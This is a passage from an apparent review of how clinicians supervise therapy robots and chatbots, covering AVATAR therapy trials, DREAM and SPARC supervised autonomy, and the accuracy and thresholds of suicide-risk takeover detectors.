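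The researchers used these interviews to build a model of therapy as two cycles, one inside the other. The outer cycle takes months or years. A specialist assesses the child, the therapist agrees on goals with the parents, the school and often an insurer, and everyone reviews progress and revises the goals. The inner cycle takes minutes and involves only the therapist and the child. The therapist watches how the child is doing, decides what to try next, tries it and watches again.

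An operator presses buttons in the inner cycle but has to write the content for most of them in the outer cycle. Elbeleidy and colleagues therefore recommend moving slow or demanding work out of the session wherever possible, and giving therapists separate screens for writing lines and operating the robot. This makes sessions easier but adds preparation, for which American therapists often receive no pay.

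The interviewees' needs fell into six groups: preparation, variety, awareness, adaptability, documentation and evaluation. A robot helps with variety because it can read stories, play games and start conversations. It makes awareness harder because the therapist has to look away from the child to find a button.

Therapists have to prepare for a robot in unusual detail. One therapist who planned a game about colours had to type in many colours in case a child named one. But therapists who prepare more lines also have to search longer for the one they need. Another therapist kept separate sets of buttons for openings, closings and changes of activity, to avoid scrolling through screens during a conversation.

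An occupational therapist said "the biggest struggle" was replying on time while typing out a new button, and had prepared a thoughtful "Hmmmm" to fill the wait. Other therapists made technical failures part of the story. One had the robot say it was sleepy and needed a nap when its battery fell to 10%. If a child wanted a book that nobody had typed into the robot, the same therapist would explain that the robot was tired and the book would have to wait until next week.

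These excuses work because children are forgiving, as one interviewee remarked, and because the therapist is sitting beside the robot and can carry on in person if it is slow or stops working. An operator in another building can't do that as easily.

All the interviewees thought that robots helped children feel safe. One therapist joined an organisation whose robot had been visiting some schools for a year or more. The children greeted the robot as an old acquaintance, although they had never met its new operator. A remotely operated agent can thus provide continuity when staff change, but a child may not realise that the person who knew them has left.

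Elbeleidy and colleagues conclude that therapists should be able to override any function of the robot. This matters even when a person chooses every line, because remotely operated agents usually do some things by themselves. Furhat, for example, followed users with its eyes and blinked without instructions when its operators used the screen. Automatic eye contact could upset some autistic children, so a therapist should be able to turn it off.

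In group usability tests, Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2022) found that the procedure for connecting to the robot confused therapists who were new to robots. The researchers suggest modelling it on something familiar, such as a telephone call or a web address. The therapists also needed to keep clients' health information private and maintain professional boundaries with families when using electronic tools.

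### AVATAR therapy: voicing the patient's tormentor

AVATAR therapy is a treatment for people who hear distressing voices, most of whom have schizophrenia or a related disorder. Julian Leff began developing it in 2008. The patient talks to an animated face that represents the voice, and the therapist speaks for the face instead of using prepared buttons.

Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*. The patient first spends about 20 minutes designing the avatar with the therapist. Software alters the pitch, roughness and other qualities of the therapist's voice until it resembles the distressing voice the patient hears. The patient also chooses a face, which can be a devil's, a witch's or a robot's. A match of about 70% is enough.

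During the conversation, the patient and therapist sit in separate rooms, and the therapist watches the patient through a webcam. When the therapist speaks as the avatar, the software converts the therapist's voice and matches the avatar's mouth shapes to the sounds. The therapist can also speak in an unaltered voice to encourage the patient or suggest a reply. *The UK AVATAR 1 and 2 Trials for People with Distressing Voices* (Craig, Garety and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a three-way discussion between patient, therapist and voice. The patient knows who is speaking because they helped make the avatar from the therapist's voice.

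In the first conversations, the avatar repeats the voice's actual words, which are often insults or threats, and the patient practises answering back. Over the following sessions, the therapist makes the avatar concede, become less hostile and eventually become supportive. The conversations take up about ten minutes of a session that lasts just over an hour. The therapist and patient spend the rest preparing for them and discussing them afterwards.

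In AVATAR therapy, remote operation is the treatment itself, not a safeguard. The therapist, speaking as the avatar, deliberately says things such as "you are worthless" to a person with psychosis, at a strength the patient can bear, and responds at once to how the patient takes them. An autonomous chatbot that said this would have failed badly, and any sensible filter would block the message. The patient is safe only if the therapist judges this well and can stop. *Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Montreal version in which the therapist watches through a one-way mirror and can pause the scene, make the avatar disappear and speak as themselves.

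### What the AVATAR trials found

The trial results are effect sizes, which give the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

AVATAR1, a single-site trial, compared AVATAR therapy with supportive counselling. By 12 weeks, the severity of voices had fallen substantially more with AVATAR therapy than with counselling, and Garety and colleagues put the effect size for distress at about 0.8. A small group of experienced therapists delivered the treatment, so it was unclear whether others could do as well.

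AVATAR2 tested this with 19 therapists, only two of whom had worked on the first trial, and 345 patients at four sites in England and Scotland. Garety and colleagues randomly assigned 116 patients to a brief version of six sessions and 114 to an extended version of 12, which also explored how the voice related to the patient's life history. The other 115 received only their usual care. The main outcome was distress caused by the voices, scored from 0 to 20, and patients began at nearly 16.

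After 16 weeks, distress had fallen by 1.05 points more with the brief version than with usual care (effect size 0.38) and by 1.60 points more with the extended version (effect size 0.58). By 28 weeks, the effects had shrunk to 0.22 and 0.38, and neither was statistically significant. The extended version reduced how often patients heard voices at both 16 and 28 weeks, with effect sizes of 0.30 and 0.43.

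The effect on distress was smaller than in AVATAR1. The choice of comparison can't easily explain this, since the counselling used in AVATAR1 should be harder to beat than the usual care used in AVATAR2. More likely reasons are that AVATAR2 involved a wider range of therapists and clinics, or that the first trial overestimated the effect. Because the comparison group in AVATAR2 received no additional therapy, the trial also can't separate the effect of the avatar from that of several hours with an attentive therapist.

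Only 58% of patients completed the extended version, compared with 82% for the brief one. Garety and colleagues suspect that some people dropped out because the extended version worked directly on trauma. An independent committee judged that the treatment had not caused any serious adverse event, but could not rule out a connection in six cases, five of them in the extended group.

The Danish Challenge trial, which used virtual reality headsets, recorded more adverse effects. In *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*, Opper, Henges and colleagues (2026) report that voices temporarily got worse for 52 of 140 participants during the early sessions. Five hospital admissions and one case of self-harm may have been connected with the treatment. Therapists expect some distress when exposing people to what they fear, but these figures are a reason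 to have someone present who can stop the avatar.

Opper and colleagues pooled eight trials with 978 participants. At the end of therapy, AVATAR therapy had reduced the severity of voices by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison treatments, and about three months later the difference was 0.25. The two trials with a low risk of bias, AVATAR2 and Challenge, included 63% of the participants and gave similar results, so the weaker trials don't account for the benefit. Patients' quality of life did not improve significantly, and only one trial followed people for longer than about three months after treatment. Two of the reviewers, Olivier Percie du Sert and Izabela Stefaniak, had led some of the pooled trials.

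The newest trial, in Montreal, compared the virtual reality version of AVATAR therapy with cognitive behavioural therapy aimed at voices. Beaudoin and colleagues assigned 136 people whose schizophrenia had not responded to medication to nine sessions of one or the other. Both groups improved, but three months after treatment the virtual reality group had less severe voices, with an effect size of 0.61. The other outcomes did not differ between the groups.

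Both groups in Montreal received the same number of sessions, so extra attention is a less likely explanation for the result than in AVATAR2. But British guidelines recommend at least 16 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, and patients in this trial had nine. The trial shows that AVATAR therapy did better than a short course of cognitive behavioural therapy, but not how it compares with a full one.

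These results don't show that a human has to voice the avatar, because the comparison groups had no avatar at all, rather than one that ran by itself. The only hint about whether this is necessary comes from a small trial by Stefaniak and colleagues, in which the therapist and patient both talked to a pre-programmed avatar. It found a large benefit, but only 14 people received the treatment, the others were on a waiting list, and Opper and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high.

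In 2024, Garety and colleagues announced plans for avatars that use artificial intelligence to hold these conversations, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. Patients already receive recordings of their sessions to play at home, but not all of them listen. An avatar that responds to them might hold their attention better. Its developers would have to decide how cruel the avatar may be without a therapist monitoring the conversation.

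### Virtual reality exposure

Therapists also control virtual characters in exposure therapy for anxiety, in which patients face what they fear until the fear subsides. A person with social phobia, an intense fear of other people's judgement, might practise a job interview or return a greeting at a party. Most such systems run in a clinic, where the therapist can directly adjust the scene, making a character friendlier or an audience more bored as the patient's anxiety changes.

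*Home-Based Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy with Virtual Health Agent Support* (Hartanto, Brinkman and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that makes these adjustments automatically so that patients can use it at home. The therapist sets a target range for the patient's anxiety before the session. Every four minutes, the system combines the patient's heart rate with a spoken anxiety rating and makes the characters more or less critical to keep the patient within that range.

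The characters recognise only a few keywords, and otherwise ask questions and give replies that suit almost any answer, like the stock replies in the PEERbots collections. Hartanto and colleagues accept some inappropriate replies because the purpose is to provoke manageable anxiety, which an awkward conversation can also do. Delay and misunderstanding would matter far more in a session where the patient is trying to explain something.

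Five patients tried the system, and their anxiety ratings and heart rates gradually fell. The pilot was small and had no comparison group whose therapists controlled the scene, so it can't show what patients lose when the therapist hands over control.

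## Supervised autonomy: the agent proposes and the therapist can override

A therapist who speaks through a robot has to make every decision, even the trivial ones. Under supervised autonomy, the software makes most of these decisions. If its choices are usually good, the therapist should be free to watch the child instead of a control screen.

DREAM, an autism therapy project that the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019, is a well-documented attempt at supervised autonomy. Psychologists in Romania worked with engineers in Belgium, Britain, Sweden and France to turn a NAO robot into a play partner for young autistic children. The children used it to practise imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means looking at the same thing as another person.

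*How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for moving away from Wizard of Oz operation. This method requires an extra person to run the robot, and because the robot doesn't record how the child performed, staff have to work that out after the session. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2019) adds that the operator has to understand the treatment, which makes the extra person more expensive.

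The therapist would set the goals and could override any action by the agent before it happened. The team chose this over full autonomy because they expected the software to make mistakes and wanted every action to suit the child and the treatment.

### From the child's movement to the robot's next action

Suppose the robot raises both arms and asks the child to copy it. Three cameras and two Kinects, which measure depth as well as colour, record the child's face, gaze and joints. Software then uses these measurements to classify the child's response, for example as "copied the movement" or "has lost interest". According to the DREAM project, the software learns to sort the sensor data into categories that therapists use.

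The software then has to choose an action. The DREAM project's *D6.3.2 Deliberative Subsystem* (2016), a design report, describes scripts that therapists write in advance. Each step could list the robot's starting state, an action and the state that should follow. If the child copies the robot's arm movements, the software moves to the next step. If the child has turned away, the software can leave the script and propose an action to regain the child's attention.

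The proposal appears on the therapist's screen. The therapist can let it stand or pick a different action, and the robot then acts. The software records any correction, and the cycle begins again when the child responds.

The software's mistaken judgements about a child are hard to spot from its proposals alone. If the screen displays only "praise the child", the therapist can't tell whether the software detected a correct movement or mistook a scratch of the head for one. Mistaken praise does little harm, but the robot may then move on to a harder exercise before the child is ready. If the therapist can see and correct the software's judgement as well as its proposal, one correction can prevent several later errors.

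Some actions are also outside the therapist's control. DREAM's software reacts to certain events immediately, without waiting for anyone, because a robot that turned towards a noise several seconds late would look odd. The design includes an alarm to call for help when the robot can't act for a technical or ethical reason, and an early paper from the project suggested that the robot should sometimes return control to the therapist.

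### If the therapist does nothing

In DREAM's design, the robot carries out its proposal unless the therapist chooses something else. The table below compares this rule with one that makes the robot wait for approval, using an imaginary session with 60 proposals, 54 good and 6 bad.

| | The action goes ahead unless stopped | The action waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work for a therapist who catches everything | 6 bad proposals to stop | 54 good proposals to approve |
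| Result if the therapist misses one proposal in ten | About one bad action every other session | About five unwanted pauses every session |
| What the software can learn from the therapist's silence | That the action was acceptable, which may be false | Nothing |

Letting the agent's proposed actions go ahead by default saves work whenever more than half of them are good, but the therapist has to read each one before the time to override it runs out.

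If the robot waits for approval before acting, the therapist's lapses are safer but more noticeable. A robot that freezes five times in a session may lose the child's interest. Approving 54 proposals is also nearly as much work as operating the robot, and it makes automation bias more likely.

A designer can apply different rules to different actions. A badly timed "well done" is nearly harmless and can go ahead, while a sudden loud noise is worth holding for the therapist's approval. The case for holding is also stronger when a language model writes the lines, because the worst a scripted robot can do is say a familiar line at the wrong moment. A text chatbot can wait longer for approval without seeming broken, although approving messages for thousands of patients raises other problems.

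### What the DREAM trials found

The team began with Wizard of Oz sessions that imitated how the supervised robot would behave. Each child had six to eight baseline sessions, then eight with the robot and eight with a human partner, in random order. Another person helped the child in both kinds of session. Esteban and colleagues report that the robot was at least as effective as the human partner for turn-taking, especially with children with weaker skills. It did about as well for joint attention but seemed less effective for imitation.

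*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports the two randomised trials that followed. In the clinic trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 received 12 sessions of either robot-assisted or conventional therapy. The two treatments had equivalent outcomes, but children were more engaged with the robot. The other trial tested a simpler set-up, suitable for schools or homes, with 63 children whose average age was 5.9. After five sessions, the outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

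A human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy, according to the news release accompanying Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*. MedPath's copy of the clinic trial's registration lists eight planned 45-minute sessions rather than the published 12, which may include assessments.

The clinic trial's finding of "equivalent" results is limited because the trial was probably too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either treatment. If its 69 children were split about evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation in each direction. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that no group went without therapy. Some of the improvement in both groups may have come from growing older.

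The measure of engagement was how much the children smiled and made eye contact, but smiling at a robot is not the aim of the treatment. In the simpler set-up, children imitated the robot better than they imitated a person. This may make practice easier, but the children still need to be able to imitate people.

Neither trial can show whether the therapist's power to override the robot improved the results. That would require a group that used the same robot without an override, and perhaps another that used it under full remote control. In their summary of the trials, David and colleagues do not report how often supervisors overruled the robot. A robot overruled on 2% of its proposals would be nearly autonomous, whereas supervisors who overruled half would still be doing much of an operator's work.

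The clinic system also still needed an extra person. Mazel and Matu describe an assistant who controlled the robot while the therapist worked with the child, and a trained psychologist who corrected the software's interpretations where necessary. For ordinary schools and clinics, they developed DREAM Lite, which has no external sensors and lets the therapist run the robot from a tablet without an assistant. The robot's autonomy was meant to replace the assistant, but they acknowledge that removing the sensors greatly reduced its ability to make decisions.

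The simpler set-up in the second trial was probably DREAM Lite, although Mazel and Matu said DREAM Lite was compared with a waiting list rather than with standard treatment. If so, the trial is better evidence for having a therapist use a tablet than for supervised autonomy.

### How an agent learns from corrections

DREAM's engineers wanted the robot to learn from corrections as it worked, so that therapists wouldn't have to repeat them, but the usual methods were unsuitable for therapy. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn a reward, so it has to make mistakes to learn. Even if a therapist supplies the rewards, they come after the child has experienced the action. Software can instead learn to copy a therapist from recordings of remotely operated sessions, but it stops learning when the recordings end.

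Emmanuel Senft and colleagues at Plymouth University developed an alternative called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). The robot starts with no knowledge, and a person chooses all its actions at first. The software immediately starts learning from these choices and proposing actions. The person can accept a proposal, cancel it or choose another action. If the person does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay, and the software treats it as acceptable. As the proposals improve, the person should have less to do.

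*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes software that uses instance-based learning, which stores individual examples rather than reducing them to general rules. Each example records an action, the relevant features of the situation and the person's verdict. To propose an action, this kind of software looks for stored examples that resemble the current situation.

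A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of one correction. Suppose the software describes a child's situation with two numbers. The first is the number of seconds since the child last responded, divided by ten. The second is 0 if the child is looking at the robot and 1 if looking away. The similarity of two situations is 1 minus the average of the squared differences between their numbers, so identical situations score 1.

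The software has stored one approved example, in which the robot repeated an instruction to a child who was looking at it but had been silent for 8 seconds (0.8, 0). Now the child has again been silent for 8 seconds, but is looking away (0.8, 1). The similarity is only 1 − (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.50, but the software has no other example, so it proposes repeating the instruction. The therapist sees that the child isn't listening and chooses "wave and say the child's name" instead. The software stores this choice as a second example.

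| The child's next silence | Score for repeating the instruction | Score for waving | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds, looking away (0.6, 1) | 0.48 | 0.98 | Wave |
| 6 seconds, looking at the robot (0.6, 0) | 0.98 | 0.48 | Repeat the instruction |

One correction is enough to change what the robot proposes for a distracted child, without making it wave at a child who is only thinking.

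An error that nobody corrects has just as much influence. Suppose the therapist was tying another child's shoelace and missed the original proposal. The robot would repeat the instruction to a child who wasn't listening, and the software would store the action as if the therapist had approved it. The next time the child looked away for 6 seconds, repeating the instruction would score 0.98 instead of 0.48, and the robot would make the same mistake again.

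Software could reduce this risk by recording whether a person actively accepted each action or merely let it happen, and by giving less weight to silence. A therapist could also review and delete doubtful examples after the session. Requiring approval for every action would stop the robot from learning from silence, but a therapist who approved proposals without reading them would still train it to repeat its errors.

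### SPARC in the classroom

Senft and colleagues tested SPARC in education, not therapy. Children aged eight to ten played a touchscreen game about food webs, trying to keep ten animals alive by finding the right food for each. A NAO robot offered hints and encouragement. Its software took in 210 measurements, such as the distances between animals, and chose among 655 possible actions.

The study had 75 children in three equal groups. With one group, a psychology PhD student, called the "teacher", supervised the robot while it learned. The student later became a co-author but did not know the hypotheses at the time. With another group, the robot acted by itself, using what it had learned from the teacher. With the last group, the robot gave the initial instructions but no help during the game. The researchers excluded data from children with special educational needs, so the results may not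 apply to autism therapy.

In one session, the teacher accepted one of the robot's proposals 16.9 seconds into a round and replaced another less than four seconds later. At 44.4 seconds, the teacher had the robot move a mouse closer to some wheat. The child tried other animals first, then fed the wheat to the mouse.

After just over three hours of training with 25 children, the robot could run without supervision. It used the same kinds of action as the teacher, with similar timing, though it used some more often and others less. Children in the two groups with a helpful robot found more correct pairs of animal and food than those whose robot gave no help, but all three groups improved by similar amounts on tests of what they had learned. The researchers point out that they did not compare the trained robot with one that gave random or pre-programmed hints, which might have worked just as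 well.

With real children, the numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals the teacher rejected and actions the teacher initiated all stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last. In an earlier laboratory test, however, where a second robot played the child, supervisors of a learning robot had intervened less and felt less burdened than supervisors of one that did not learn.

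The teacher's diary suggests why. By the third session, the teacher was cancelling every proposal to make sure no inappropriate ones got through. In the thirteenth, the teacher noticed that many of the proposals they had been automatically skipping were good. Even after many sessions, when controlling the robot had become "really easy", the teacher still tended to block valid proposals. Senft and colleagues attribute this to the robot making proposals too often, which left the teacher too little time to judge each one.

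This is a drawback of letting actions go ahead by default. A supervisor who can't keep up must either let everything through or block everything, and both give the software misleading feedback. If good proposals are blocked, the software may learn to stop making them. A robot that made fewer proposals, or let the supervisor set the pace, would probably have learned more from the same three hours.

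The teacher nevertheless reported that the work became lighter, and began typing notes on a laptop while supervising. Practice may have made each intervention easier without reducing their number, so counting interventions doesn't fully measure workload. The study had only one teacher, so it also can't show whether a more trusting supervisor would have intervened less.

### Simpler ways to share control

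Therapists can share control with an agent even without cameras around the table or software that learns. KASPAR, a child-sized robot from the University of Hertfordshire, has touch sensors on its body. *How to Implement Robots in Interventions for Children with Autism?* (Huijnen, Lexis and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to run it: the robot reacts automatically to touch, a professional or child uses a remote control, or both happen in the same session. In the mixed mode, the therapist can add actions while the robot handles simple reactions. Unlike DREAM, KASPAR doesn't display a proposed action and wait for a decision, so the therapist may not be able to stop an automatic reaction in time.

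Fixed rules can cover some of these cases. In Huijnen and colleagues' focus groups, mostly with professionals who work with autistic children, participants said KASPAR should announce any song or unusual sound before playing it, because many autistic children are sensitive to noise. Such a rule protects children better than an override, because a therapist who reacts to an alarming sound does so after the child has heard it.

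A therapist can also correct the robot's interpretation of the child rather than its actions. Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Emotion Recognition in Robot-Supported Interventions in Autism*, see promise in robots that respond to a child's emotions, but a robot that misreads an emotion will respond to the wrong one. Nagae and Lee (2022), in *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA*, gave the therapist a numeric keypad to correct the robot's interpretation.

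Eleven children played a game in which a NAO robot asked them to look happy, sad, angry or surprised. Software read the child's face, and the robot announced the result and showed it in the colour of its eyes. The therapist then pressed a key to mark the reading right or wrong. If it was right, the game continued with the remaining emotions. Otherwise, the child tried again. The therapist could also move the game on when the robot got stuck.

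The keypad takes the therapist little effort to use, but the child hears the robot's mistake before the therapist can correct it. A child who is trying to look sad may conclude that their own expression was wrong. Nagae and Lee also tried to identify the emotions afterwards from the children's skin conductance, which changes with sweating. They were right only 34% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four emotions, and they recognised sadness less than 10% of the time. A therapist would constantly have to correct a robot that relied on this signal.

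Clinicians can also limit a language model before the conversation begins. In *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024), experts write a script in ordinary language and divide it into sections. One section might tell the model to greet the patient and answer questions, and another to choose an exercise. Before each reply, the model judges whether it has finished the current section and, if so, moves to the next section that the script allows.

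Because the model is always in one of a fixed number of sections, a clinician can check where it is and how it got there. Wasenmüller and colleagues give it instructions for a whole section rather than a single reply, so that it can answer an unexpected remark and return to its task. They tested two versions in 100 conversations with patients played by a language model. The eight-section script was adapted from a chatbot that psychologists had designed for stress during the COVID-19 pandemic. The test showed that the method can work, but not that it is safe or helps real patients.

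A script of this kind controls the order of topics much better than the wording. In one sample conversation, the model introduces itself as "Dr. Smith, your AI Therapist", although the script's opening section requires only a name and a statement that it is an AI therapist. A patient could easily take the title to mean that a doctor was involved. To prevent this, a clinician would still have to check the message before the patient saw it, or write a rule against using such titles.

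Drafting tools leave a human in charge of the conversation. Kearns (2023), in *Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference*, built one for nurses and psychologists who deliver problem-solving therapy, a structured treatment that helps people choose goals and find solutions to everyday difficulties. The software estimates how the patient feels, tracks the stage of the session and suggests replies, which reach the patient only through the human supporter.

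In tests with two virtual patients, one with sleep problems and one with stress, the tool helped supporters respond faster and with more accurate empathy. Kearns hopes such tools will let health workers without mental health training deliver this kind of therapy. However, these workers, like untrained parents operating a therapy robot, may not recognise a bad suggestion.

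## Takeover during a conversation: triggers, thresholds and handover

A clinician who takes over only when alerted does not have to watch the whole session, unlike one who supervises each of the agent's actions. A takeover starts when software or a person detects a problem and alerts a clinician. The agent holds the patient's attention while the clinician catches up on the conversation, and the clinician then speaks in the agent's place. Afterwards, the clinician hands the conversation back or ends it. If any step fails, a patient in danger may be left talking to the software.

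### A listening agent with an operator on call

A system built at Kyoto University goes through most of these steps in a low-stakes setting. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated character that listens while people talk about topics such as a recent holiday. The character mostly makes listening noises, repeats a word, asks a short question or gives a stock reply such as "I see". A remote operator can see and hear the user, and can click a microphone icon to speak through the character. As in AVATAR therapy, software alters the operator's voice and moves the character's lips to match.

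In pilot tests, the operators decided for themselves when to step in. Nearly half never intervened, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than one without an operator. The team suspected that the operators were unused to the task, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when the conversation was failing.

The team therefore added a prompt, which appears with an explanation when any of these conditions is met:

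- The user has been silent for more than four seconds.
- The user's last two turns were each shorter than 20 speech sounds.
- The agent has given three stock replies in a row.
- None of the agent's last four replies contained an emotional reaction or a follow-up question.

The team wrote these rules by hand rather than training a predictor. They set the values using recordings of earlier sessions, so that most conversations would trigger a prompt but the agent would still do most of the talking. They did not measure how often the prompts coincided with a real loss of interest. The rules about the agent's replies partly detect faults, because the agent falls back on stock replies when it can't reliably make out what the user said.

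Sixty students then had eight-minute conversations, 20 with the autonomous agent, 20 with a human speaking through the agent throughout, and 20 with the mixed system. The operator of the mixed system took over a median of 4.5 times per session and spoke for about three seconds each time. Students rated the mixed system higher than the autonomous one for empathy and interest, but not significantly higher for naturalness, satisfaction or timing. Full human operation scored highest on every measure. Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that takeovers improved the conversation, and four disagreed that the timing was appropriate.

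The students using the mixed system knew that a person was listening, which may have made the agent seem more interested even when the operator said nothing. The study also had only one operator for this system, who knew its purpose. The system's rules detect boredom rather than danger, so a suicidal patient who talks fluently and at length might never trigger them.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) suggests that choosing when to step in is much harder during a conversation than afterwards. It tested when language models would join a group chat. When the models could see the whole conversation, people endorsed the models' choices about as often as one another's. When the models had to decide as the chat unfolded, they found the best moment less than a third as often as people did. They came in 11 turns too early on average, in chats with a median length of 52 turns. Group chats differ from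 therapy, but a takeover detector that does well on finished transcripts may also do worse live.

### What can trigger a takeover

The simplest trigger is a button that lets the patient ask for a person. It needs no detection software, but the patients in most danger may be the least likely to press it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Asked how a chatbot should respond if someone disclosed suicidal thoughts, 21.8% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. Participants with the most signs of risk had the weakest preference for crisis resources or a human over continued conversation. About a fifth of respondents had turned to AI because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. One worried that being hospitalised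 would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care. Respondents were answering about an imagined crisis and may want something different in a real one.

Keyword triggers detect words such as "suicide" or "overdose". They are fast and easy for a clinician to inspect, but miss indirect language. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, participants judged that the chatbots Wysa and Replika took too long to recognise a crisis and needed a direct statement of serious risk to do so. *Beyond Simulations* describes a user of the chatbot Ash who invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm, and colours for urgency. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". Ash's separate risk detector missed later messages written only in the code, but the conversational model interpreted them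 correctly and offered crisis resources.

A questionnaire can find people with thoughts of death or self-harm who would never mention them in conversation. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested this with Sona, a wellness chatbot. Participants answered a standard question about how often they had thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and any answer above "not at all" sent an alert to a clinician. In the second phase of the study, the question produced 234 alerts and the chatbot conversations produced 50. However, the question also counts passive thoughts of death, so many alerts concerned people in no immediate danger.

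Risk classifiers are trained on labelled examples to sort messages into risky and safe. A second language model can then examine the flagged messages, which takes longer but allows for context. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair, built by Sword Health. A small classifier reads each message along with the conversation so far. If it flags something, a reasoning model checks whether the patient is in danger now, or is exaggerating or describing the past.

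Clinicians or other trained staff can also decide for themselves that something is wrong. At Supportiv, an American peer-support service, a trained moderator leads each small group chat and can start the suicide protocol at any time, with or without an alert. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software identified suicidal thoughts before the moderator did in about 80% of cases, and that the moderator was at least as fast in the rest.

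Supportiv's moderators were much more ready to act than Kyoto's operators, probably because they were trained to do so and were already taking part in the conversation. A clinician who has been watching silently may need a prompt to act. All the researchers in the Supportiv study work for the company or used to.

### How accurate the detectors are

A detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe conversations it does not flag.

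| Detector | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sona's language model | 367 benchmark conversations | 100% (58 of 58) | 99.4% (307 of 309) |
| The language model used to audit Ash | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% (589 of 594) |
| Sword Health's classifier and checking model | 400 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% |

Limits in the tests weaken both perfect scores. Sona's safe conversations contained no warning signs, so the test left out ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of studies of older chatbots, found that the chatbots agreed adequately with clinical judgements at very low and very high risk but failed at the levels between. The Ash sample had only six conversations with suicide or self-harm content, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

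Neither model could have started a takeover in these studies, because Sona's is run on the transcript after the conversation ends and Ash's was part of a later audit. That audit of 20,000 conversations found 80 with suicide or self-harm content that Ash's live detector had missed. The agent had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

Sword Health's system runs during the conversation, but its results for individual messages are much weaker. It flagged only 57% of the messages that psychologists considered risky. In 55% of the risky conversations, it raised its first alarm at the same message as the psychologists. It was one turn late in 14%, was at least two turns late in 21%, missed 8% entirely, and was early in the rest.

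Some of this lateness reflects disagreement about when a conversation becomes dangerous. In a quarter of the conversations where more than one psychologist saw a risk, they placed its start more than one turn apart. A detector can't reliably match a moment that experts dispute, but a clinic can still set it to err on the early side.

The simulated patients came from Reddit posts in *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark created with clinicians. It covers seven kinds of crisis, including suicide, domestic violence and child abuse, and labels when the crisis occurred. The timing matters because a patient who describes a suicide attempt ten years ago needs a different response from one who is planning an attempt tonight. Sona's test used a related set of conversations, so both tests may have missed the same problems.

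### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when few patients are in danger. Suppose 1% of a service's 10,000 conversations involve a patient at real risk, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would correctly flag about 90 conversations and falsely flag about 495.

| | At real risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 |
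| No alert | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are real. Improving sensitivity so that the detector caught all 100 at-risk patients would raise that share only to 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the false alerts from 495 to 99, and almost half of all alerts would then be real. A second model that checks the first one's alerts can therefore help a lot, provided it does not filter out real ones. Only another trigger can find the ten at-risk patients who set off no alert.

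With Sword Health's sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 85%, the same service would get 92 real alerts and 1,485 false ones. The Ash sample shows the effect in real use. Six of its conversations, exactly 1%, contained suicide or self-harm content. The audit model flagged all six and five others, so nearly half of its flags were wrong even with a specificity of 99.2%.

The audit team ran the model four times on each conversation. At first, it sent clinicians any conversation that the model flagged at least once but the live detector had missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the team raised the requirement to three flags out of four.

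The same detector gives a larger share of correct alerts where danger is more common. If 10% of patients were at real risk, two-thirds of the alerts in the example would be correct. An alert is therefore more trustworthy in a clinic for people who have recently attempted suicide than in a general wellness app.

### When to interrupt

An alert that is probably false may still justify a takeover, because a missed crisis can cost far more than an unnecessary conversation with a clinician. The clinician should take over when

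p × H × s > C

where *p* is the chance of harm if nobody intervenes, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of it that a clinician can prevent, and *C* is the cost of interrupting. That cost includes the patient's loss of privacy and the clinician's time. Suppose a clinic values the harm at 100 and the interruption at 2, and expects a clinician to prevent half of the harm. A takeover is then worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 2 / (100 × 0.5), or 4%.

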